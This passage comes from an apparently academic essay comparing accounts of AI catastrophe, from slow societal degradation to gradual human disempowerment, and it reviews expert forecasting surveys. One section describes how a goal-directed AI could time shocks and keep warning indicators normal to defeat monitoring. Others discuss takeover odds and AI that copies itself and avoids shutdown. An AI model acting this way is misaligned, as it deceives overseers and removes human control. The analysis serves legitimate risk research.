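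In the pasture model, a collapsed system stays down only if the pressure on it stays high, which suggests a further difficulty for Kasirzadeh. In her 2040 scenario, the pressure comes largely from AI systems that run on electricity, and the collapse begins with a loss of power. If that reduced c from 2.6 to 1.5, the model would return to a healthy level of about 8.2. For the collapse to be permanent, something else must keep society down, such as the wars at the end of her scenario, the loss of skills that nobody can teach any more, or AI systems that survive the crisis and continue as before. She mentions the wars but does not argue that they would prevent recovery permanently.

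Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading that avoids this problem, in which accumulation leads to a catastrophe that is not existential. A collapse that kills hundreds of millions of people and takes a century to repair would qualify. Past collapses would support this version of the argument because they show that complex societies can fail.

People might also prevent the collapse by reacting to the decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes harm worse but not the resistance that could check it. In the model, this resistance would make c fall when x does. But the pressure may be hard to reduce at its source. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which adopts the accumulative definition for its category of gradual loss of control, notes that people want the general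 abilities that create the hazard. Most risk management would therefore have to come later, when AI enters workplaces and people lose income.

### Unspecified thresholds

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the effects of many small disruptions are too complex to track. She replies that this complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to the connections that matter, and calls for monitoring to detect critical thresholds and early signs of instability.

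Her paper does not say where the thresholds lie or how to measure them. A footnote lists sources for setting them, including historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but leaves their values for others to examine. That is honest, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. If a society looks stable for twenty years, a defender can reply that its resilience was declining unseen, as Lake Michigan's did before the trout disappeared. The reply may be correct, but a defender could give it whatever happened. To be testable, the hypothesis needs to make a prediction, for example that towns relying on one automated service will take longer to recover when it fails than similar towns that do not rely on it, and that the difference will grow with each year of reliance.

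Such tests are lacking partly because of the kind of harm involved. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many conversations, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider. A reviewer who reads any single answer will find nothing wrong.

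Such a harm is hard to see because no single output is bad. It is hard to attribute, since a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may be using it because they were already becoming isolated. It is hard to measure because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should not call a system safe for long use merely because they found no unacceptable answer in a sample. They also state that long use is not harmful in itself, and that the assistant in their example is an illustration rather than a finding.

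### Ranking harms by size

Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about how slow harms compare with sudden ones, because the comparison depends on how losses are counted. Suppose one failure of the fertiliser service costs 1,000 large farmers $10,000 each, out of yearly incomes of $200,000, and another costs 100,000 smallholders $90 each, out of yearly incomes of $900. The first failure looks slightly worse in total, at $10 million against $9 million. But economists often measure welfare by the logarithm of income, which makes a 10 per cent loss equally bad for a rich person and a poor one. On that measure, the smallholders' loss is about 200 times the large farmers'.

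This is the main theoretical point behind Galaz and colleagues' concern with distribution, and it applies to averages as well as totals. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood in some, worse mood in others, and little change in the rest. An average across all of them would describe few of them well. Dividing people into groups can also mislead, because a researcher who checks enough groups will find some that, by chance, appear harmed.

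Giving more weight to poor people does not, however, settle the dispute in favour of the slow account. An event that killed everyone would kill the smallholders too, so a person can care most about those who are worst off and still put extinction first. To give the slow account priority, its defenders need a further reason, and they might argue that its harms are more likely, that they have already begun, or that people know better how to reduce them. Li and colleagues do not rank the risks. They claim only that low visibility is a bad reason to give a risk less attention. That is right, but it also applies to the risk from a misaligned system that hides its intentions.

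### What the slow account leaves out

The farm software does not act on purpose and the pest does not wait for a weak year, but an agent with its own goals might do both. In the pasture model at c = 2.5, random shocks will mostly be too small or too far apart to do lasting damage. An agent that knew the tipping level could wait until the system was weak and then cause a loss just above 2.15, or hold back several small shocks and release them together. It could also raise the pressure, c, itself. The equation treats c as an outside condition, so it does not model an opponent who can change it.

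Such an agent would also defeat much of the monitoring that Kasirzadeh recommends. A slowing recovery is a useful warning in ecosystems because grass and fish do not try to hide it. A system that understood the indicators could keep them normal until it was ready to act, which is the behaviour Carlsmith fears from a misaligned system that performs well for years. Galaz and colleagues discuss malicious attacks on farms, but the attackers they describe are people who exploit weak points in the network.

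The slow account also has a gap when pressure rises quickly. Warning signs appear in the model because the pressure rises slowly enough for the system to settle at each new level. If c jumped from 1 to 3, the system would never pass through the range between 2 and 2.6, where recovery slows most visibly. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in non-biological systems the strength of the warning depends partly on how fast the transition happens. Kasirzadeh proposes distributed oversight by many sector bodies for accumulative risks, but these bodies would need time to collect and compare reports. She accepts that the decisive route would also need centralised control and rapid response, so this is a limit of the slow account alone, not of her whole proposal.

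The slow account also relies on learning from mistakes. Galaz and colleagues recommend adaptive governance, in which authorities change the rules as they observe the effects. That suits a problem in which farmers can use what they learn from one bad season in the next, but not an error that removes the ability to respond. A good record also gives less reassurance here than it seems to. Suppose that companies have released 300 powerful AI systems without a catastrophe, and that each release carried the same independent risk. Those 300 successes would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk greater than about 1 per cent per release. If the risk were 1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 releases would be 63 per cent, and if that catastrophe were permanent, nobody could use what they learned from it.

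## Gradual disempowerment, where the two accounts meet

Slow harms usually leave people time to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term gradual disempowerment for people's loss of influence as AI takes over their roles, a slow harm that people might eventually be unable to correct.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's large institutions broadly produce what people want. People ensure this partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because factories need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and broadcasters need audiences. This dependence gives some influence even to people who have no vote, since a ruler whose subjects starve loses revenue and an army.

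Suppose a government spends 50 million on schools, and the pupils later earn enough to pay an extra 60 million in income tax. The schools pay for themselves, even if the ministers don't care about children. If AI then does most of the work and wages fall to a tenth of their old level, the same schools bring in only 6 million. The government may still fund them, but only out of goodwill or because voters insist.

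The group admits that nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so it is hard to test how much it matters. Even the worst regimes of the past relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. The closest comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Many such states give their citizens little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may outlast the dependence that helped to create them.

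One objection in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is that humans were never in control. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity steers itself deliberately, but the argument about dependence doesn't require such control. A shopper has no control over a supermarket chain but still benefits from the chain's need for customers.

### Economy, culture and state

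In the economy, the pressure comes from competition. CBS News gives the example of a hammer company whose owner can buy robots that make hammers far faster than people, and AI agents that run the business side. An owner who keeps human staff because of loyalty will have higher costs than rivals who don't, and will lose customers to them, so robots end up making the hammers anyway. The workers lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers. Competition then removes managers from economic decisions too.

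Older machines also replaced workers, who mostly found other work. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on AI becoming the cheaper or better option in nearly every role. If even one essential job required people, those who did it could still bargain, perhaps for high pay.

Culture has so far needed people to create it and pass it on. An ideology can drive its followers to murder or suicide, but one that destroys too many of them runs out of people to spread it. AI systems can write songs, choose who hears them and keep listeners company, and they can adapt all of this to each person's weaknesses. If some AI systems also learn from what others produce, ideas could spread widely with little human approval.

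A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. It may also need fewer of them to keep order. Rulers have to consider that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force would remove that possibility. Jedlička summarises the result as an effective bureaucratic state, run by AI, in which citizens have no democratic way to take part.

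People might try to use one of these systems to protect their place in another, but feedback between the systems could undermine the attempt. Suppose a parliament taxes automation to save jobs. Companies that have already automated can spend part of their higher profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax. If they succeed, they automate further and have more to spend on the next campaign. Meanwhile, the people who would defend the tax have lost income, and they get much of their news from systems that the companies run. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a later conference version of the paper, adds that AI may worsen faults that institutions already have. For example, a news site that profits from outrage would profit more from a system that is better at causing it.

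### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, even though their lives may improve. Suppose the world economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 80 of them. Decades later it produces 1,000 and people decide how to spend 160. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 80 to 16 per cent.

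In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their own survival. The other kind could lead to this one. If automated companies bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, for example, people whose income had doubled could buy only a fifth as much of either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because human life takes a lot of resources, a permanent loss of influence could end in extinction or something similar.

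This is the weakest step in the argument. A landowner gains when land prices rise, and a shareholder in an automated company receives part of its profits. People without property could be ruined while owners grew richer. That would be terrible, but some humans would still be in charge. For everyone to lose, owners would have to stop benefiting from their property. AI managers might reinvest all profits and pay shareholders nothing, or a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop protecting their property. The group points out that states have seized property and revoked rights within a few years. But in those cases other people usually gained the power. History therefore supports the fear of extreme inequality better than the fear that humanity as a whole will lose out.

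### What comes from each account

In gradual disempowerment, as in the slow-degradation account, the change is gradual, no malicious actor plans it, and each loss makes the next more likely. But humanity eventually loses control of its future permanently, as in the sudden-catastrophe account. That would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, although it lacks the single decisive event he had in mind.

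Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a trigger brings it down, also begins slowly and has an existential outcome. But her account ends in collapse, while gradual disempowerment can end in a society that works well but that people no longer steer. In her 2040 scenario, a cyberattack leaves the power out and riots begin. After the same attack in a disempowered society, automated repair crews might restore power within the hour without human direction.

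*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes politics in such a society around 2049. Elections take place and representatives approve budgets, but the budgets are recommendations from AI systems whose reasoning is too opaque for the representatives to contest.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts gradual disempowerment under Kasirzadeh's definition, which includes a trigger. The definition fits poorly, because in the paper's worked example AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until they cannot afford to live, and this needs no trigger.

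Because of this difference, someone who tracked only how quickly a society recovered from shocks might see steady improvement while its citizens lost all influence. Kasirzadeh has difficulty showing that a collapse would last, but that problem does not arise if nothing breaks, because the systems that displaced people keep running.

### RAND's formal model

A gradual loss of influence needs some measure if anyone is to notice it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal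 ones are, and who belongs to them.

The farming valley's irrigation board, for example, has five members and decides by majority, so any three who agree are a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take over *k* of the seats, the number of coalitions made up only of people is the number of ways to choose three from the remaining 5 − *k* members.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
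|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The column for people falls fastest at the first replacement, when the change looks smallest. People keep four of the five seats but lose six of their ten coalitions. After the second replacement, they still have a majority, but they can decide alone only if all three agree. After the third, they can no longer decide alone.

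The table doesn't show how the AI members vote. If they vote as the farmers they replaced would have, every decision stays the same. If they run on the same software, they may vote alike, which would give them more influence. Five members who all voted by tossing coins would each be on the winning side about 69 per cent of the time. If two AI members always agreed and the other three members tossed coins, the two would win 87.5 per cent of the time. Three AI members who always agreed would win every vote. They could do this without conspiring, because copies of one system can reach the same conclusion separately.

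This partly answers the point in Marginal Revolution that AI systems, like rich people, rarely collude on a large scale, and that American and Chinese systems are especially unlikely to. Rivalry between the two countries could limit what either country's systems do, but it would not bring back the farmers' seats, since each country could be competing to automate faster.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three routes by which AI can erode human agency, the capacity of people to make decisions together. The table illustrates one, AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that make decisions.

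Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the board shrank from five people to three, two could carry a vote. If it shrank to one, that person would decide everything. This would be the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would count as an end state, which seems right. But on that wording alone, a five-person board that acts only unanimously would also count, since its only decisive coalition is the whole board. To tell the two apart, the definition would have to include the coalition's size and membership.

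The remaining route is AI agenda control, in which people hold every seat but AI shapes the options they see. Suppose the board must choose among a canal, a reservoir and new pumps. Two members prefer the canal, then the reservoir, then the pumps. Two prefer the reservoir, then the pumps, then the canal. The fifth prefers the pumps, then the canal, then the reservoir. The canal beats the reservoir by three votes to two, the reservoir beats the pumps by four to one, and the pumps beat the canal by three to two. If the board votes on two plans and then on the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. An AI secretary that writes the agenda could get any of the three plans chosen, even though all five members are human and vote honestly.

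Counting coalitions on the board would not show whether AI systems shape which alternatives reach people, so Moon and Boudreaux want evaluators to check this as well as how many people take part. They also recommend considering a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions wherever the stakes are high. In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how a new AI model would affect human decision-making.

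### Why the loss might be permanent

Boudreaux gives three reasons in the interview why people might not recover their influence. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated.

The irrigation board shows how the first reason could begin to apply. Suppose the board chooses its own members. With two AI members, the three people can vote to restore the old board. With three AI members, the two remaining people need at least one AI vote to do so. People therefore lose control of the board at a definite point, but people elsewhere could still overrule it. The loss is permanent only when people have lost control of the parliament and courts above it in a similar way.

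A loss of skills is harder to see. *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (Liu, 2026), a student essay, compares learning to a wager that the future will reward the effort. AI worsens the odds by making competent analysis easy to get. An economic model described by MIT has a similar mechanism. People who get good answers from AI agents put less effort into learning, and that effort also maintains the knowledge a community shares. In the model, this shared knowledge has a tipping point. AI of moderate accuracy can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can do society more harm than good. A company that tests only the quality of its answers would not discover this harm. The essay and the model give reasons to expect a loss of skill, but neither measures it.

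The cost of removal is the most ordinary of the three. Companies already postpone replacing old software because too much depends on it. Such costs can delay a reversal for decades, but they do not rule one out if enough people want it.

### Resistance and uneven adoption

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out resistance. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and push back, perhaps violently.

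Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters fought for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines two political blocs, "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. People may also resist for psychological reasons, since those who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to restore it. Others would grow attached to their AI companions and defend them.

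He also objects that the scenarios assume roughly the same rollout everywhere. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both the technology and public discussion of it. AI would therefore spread at different speeds and lead to different outcomes, which makes a "global and permanent" loss harder to believe.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, in which case predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

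Part of the criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do include forces that protect people, such as the state's need for taxpayers, and argue that AI weakens these forces. They also address whether humans would notice and coordinate, and say this might not happen because companies and states could use their growing power to prevent it.

They could add that protest relies on the same dependence, since a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Suppose anger grows in proportion to the share of jobs lost, *a*, and the power of a strike in proportion to the share that remains, 1 − *a*. The product *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.09 when a tenth of jobs have gone, rises to 0.25 at one half, and falls back to 0.09 at nine tenths. In this crude model, the screenwriters succeeded early in the process, and people who waited for conclusive evidence would act too late. But the formula omits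 votes, boycotts and sabotage, which do not require a job. Jedlička's case is strongest for the early and middle years, when people have both a grievance and some leverage.

Institutional safeguards might only delay disempowerment. In simulations by Sahoo, governments repeatedly move experts from prevention to the latest visible crisis, until those governments can no longer question what AI systems recommend. Without countermeasures, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Rules that let people contest decisions, together with guaranteed attention to important problems, delay that point until year 25 to 35. The figures come from equations Sahoo designed to represent this decline, not from data on any government, so they show only that the account is internally consistent.

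Kulveit and colleagues could answer the point about uneven adoption by repeating that competitors displace those who resist. This reply is much stronger if AI speeds up growth a lot. Suppose two regions have economies of equal size, and one restricts AI and grows by 2 per cent a year. If the other grows by 5 per cent, its economy will be about twice as large after 25 years, and the cautious region could probably live with that. If the other grows by 20 per cent, its economy will be nearly 60 times as large. A cautious region that survived would also keep people who still knew how to run things, and others could learn from them.

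Jedlička concedes in turn that governments might suppress a revolt and so entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He doesn't rule out an attempted takeover by AI, and he acknowledges that he has not turned his mechanisms into a method for building better scenarios. His paper gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but a turbulent one could still leave humans disempowered.

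### AI that is loyal to its users

A different objection comes from within AI safety. Suppose researchers solve alignment at little extra cost, so that each AI system reliably does what its user wants. Everyone could then have a capable representative. People would ask it where current trends were leading, and it would warn them before they lost influence. It could also invest, negotiate and vote their shares as skilfully as any AI that worked for itself. Alignment researchers call this last idea the strategy-stealing assumption, because a loyal AI could copy whatever plan a disloyal one would use.

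Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. One reason is that most AI systems are used by organisations. A system perfectly aligned with a tax office will help citizens only as far as the tax office does.

Loyal advice can also make the problem worse when people face a collective dilemma. Suppose five companies supply one town. Each company that automates gains 10, but the wages its workers lose cost all five companies 3 each. Automating leaves a company better off by 7 whatever the others do, so each loyal adviser recommends it. When all five follow this advice, each gains 10 and loses 15, so they would all have done better by keeping their workers.

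Defenders of the objection can reply that loyal advisers could also help the five companies reach an agreement. If negotiating and enforcing it cost each company less than 5, every adviser should favour it. The disagreement is therefore largely about the cost of coordination. AI might greatly reduce that cost by drafting terms and checking compliance, but an agreement is harder to keep when a sixth company in another country has not signed it.

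People may also want things that reduce their influence. Suppose AI systems that are accountable to nobody own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest all their returns, while people own the rest and spend half of their returns. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 190 years, and at 20 per cent after only 53. A loyal AI could warn its user, but it could not prevent this outcome while respecting the user's wish to spend. A government that was still accountable to its citizens could stop the process with a tax.

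The objection is most convincing for people who already have power. Large shareholders and heads of government will surely ask their advisers whether they are about to lose it, and will act on the answer. It would then be more likely that a few people with loyal AI end up holding power. Some humans would still be in control, but most people would not, and for them the result could be little different from humanity as a whole losing control.

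### Obstacles to a takeover

Some obstacles to a takeover do little against gradual disempowerment. Guards, passwords and human approval can stop a machine that tries to take control by force, but they do not stop a manager from giving it control because it does the job better. This might make gradual disempowerment seem more likely than a takeover.

Reducing the chance of a takeover can make gradual disempowerment a much larger share of the total danger without making it much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, and the chance of gradual disempowerment is 20 per cent if no takeover happens first. The overall probability of gradual disempowerment is then 18 per cent. If better security halves the chance of a takeover, that probability rises only to 19 per cent. Its share of the total danger rises from 64 to 79 per cent, almost entirely because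 a takeover has become less likely.

The obstacles may also be weaker than they look. In his Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. If his 50 per cent replaces the 10 per cent above, the slow route falls to 10 per cent. His figure is a judgement about reckless development, and he hopes people will do better, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the first number.

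The calculation also treats the two routes as separate, although slow disempowerment could make a takeover easier. While farmers hold every seat on the irrigation board, an AI system that wants to seize the valley's water must win over three people. Once two seats belong to AI systems that share its goals, it needs to win over only one person.

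## What experts judge and where they disagree

Christiano's 50 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent are each one person's judgement. Other researchers have asked groups about AI risk, choosing some people for their knowledge of one industry and others for their record as forecasters.

### Six interviews about the environment

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed six people between August and October 2025 for *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for a German computing society. Two worked on agriculture and biodiversity, two on oil and gas, and two on waste sorting. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how people use and regulate AI in that field.

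Before the interviews, the three authors had built a framework from published research, in which conditions such as concentrated power and weak regulation set off mechanisms that spread harm to ecosystems, communities and local knowledge. The experts they interviewed gave examples of these mechanisms. One mechanism is the rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain makes an activity cheaper, so people do more of it and may use more resources overall. An expert on food security feared that AI would lead farmers to overproduce in this way. Another is lock-in, in which past choices make alternatives harder to adopt. An expert on climate policy compared AI with fracking, saying both help oil and gas companies stay competitive for longer.

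Schön and colleagues also argue that optimisation can erode resilience, a point they take largely from Galaz and colleagues. The food expert agreed, saying farmers cope better when they have several crops and techniques and can switch quickly between tools. This principle is sensible, but the study did not compare farms that use AI with farms that don't.

The paper states that its interviews are illustrations and cannot show how common any harm is. The interviews were also unlikely to contradict the framework, because one author sorted the answers into categories taken from it.

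Some answers complicate the slow-degradation account. One waste-sorting company tried to build a single model for every plant but gave up, partly because of the cost. The other waste expert found that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby. If local conditions force companies to train separate models, one faulty update is less likely to affect every customer at once. But places that cannot pay for their own model may get poor advice or none. The biodiversity expert described specialists, such as those who study spiders, as "dying out", and said the aim was now to transfer their knowledge into AI. AI might therefore preserve expertise that was already disappearing.

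### The 2023 attempt to settle the disagreement

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) describes a project to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about existential risk.

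The table gives the median answer of each group.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
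| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Their estimates moved only slightly, and some of that movement had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

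The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

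An example from the study shows why the answer to such a question would change a forecast so little. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent gives some alarming event a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it does not happen, the sceptic moves to 0.4 per cent. If it does, the sceptic moves to 3.4 per cent, still far below 20 per cent. Concerned participants looked mainly to progress in alignment research for evidence, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects, which matter a great deal to the slow-degradation account, were a weak crux for both groups.

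The groups nearly agreed on the risk over 1,000 years. That question also covered a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and average well-being below 4 out of 10, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the added outcomes. Still, the sceptics clearly did not think AI was safe. They expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, such as Carlsmith's. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

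The last row of the table comes closest to gradual disempowerment, but it does not measure harm, since some participants might have welcomed the change. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment whether it would include a future in which people defer to AI advisers that really serve their interests.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The participants made them three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the sceptics among them said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory.

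### The Institute's 2026 panel

The Institute now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The participants and questions differed from those of 2023, so comparing the two studies would not show how opinion has changed.

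This time, the Institute asked about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. It described one world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another in which AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
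|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the death toll would ever get that high, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

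Most experts thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The figure was 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for members of the public. Fifty deaths is a very low threshold next to $100 billion, so these estimates are of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither account describes such errors well, because they would be both fast and structural.

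A median can hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Slow harms on a dated scale

Most of these questions ask whether something will happen by a certain year, which suits sudden catastrophe better than slow degradation. If AI-related harms killed an extra 1 per cent of the population every year for 30 years, about a quarter of the people alive at the start would die of them. But the extra deaths in any five years would stay below 5 per cent of the population, so this would probably not count as a catastrophe under the panel's question.

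A survey that put slow and sudden risks on one scale shows the same difficulty. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

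Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent and the concentration of power at 18 per cent. With cost-effective precautions, the first two fell to 12 per cent, the same as environmental harm. The concentration of power was then at 11 per cent, as was the risk from inequality and unemployment. So the experts thought that, with these precautions, some slow structural harms were about as likely to be catastrophic as the leading sudden ones.

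That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Saeri and colleagues described the precautions vaguely, so different experts may have imagined different policies. A loss of $100 billion is also a low threshold for a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina alone would exceed it, going by Carlsmith's figure of about six Katrinas to a trillion dollars.

The scale causes a different problem for slow harms. Overreliance on AI came 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but 20th when those with relevant knowledge rated severity. The difference may come partly from who answered, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find the thresholds easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts worried that overreliance could reshape business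 and society even without a catastrophe. The thresholds also leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. A harm that cost $15 billion a year would fall into that gap over five years, at $75 billion, but would cost $300 billion over 20 years.

A forecasting question with a fixed date can still capture a slow harm if someone already measures that harm. The 2026 panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already have that label. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight would join them. No comparable index measures how well a society could manage without its AI systems.

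A precisely worded forecasting question can exclude relevant events. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

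The Institute itself once misreported a forecast. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario had come closest to reality, but presented the answer as the probability of that scenario. A forecaster can be sure that 23 per cent of a panel will choose a scenario without giving that scenario a 23 per cent chance. After readers objected, the Institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

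### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say the sudden-catastrophe account draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

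Hoes does not seem to have hoped for a result that favoured the sudden-catastrophe account. In a post announcing the paper, she called its subject "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticises that phrase but welcomes the finding.

The experiments answer the charge only as it applies to ordinary readers' concern. In a University of Zurich (2025) announcement, Hoes said only that one discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of the other. People can worry more about both kinds of risk at once, but money, staff and parliamentary time are limited. A regulator with ten inspectors cannot send all ten to check hiring software and all ten to check for misaligned agents. Researchers would have to follow budgets and laws to test whether attention to one risk takes resources from the other.

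Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction did. Some of the researchers work for a group that campaigns on AI, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since messages about extinction can be less persuasive without distracting anyone.

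### What agreement can prove

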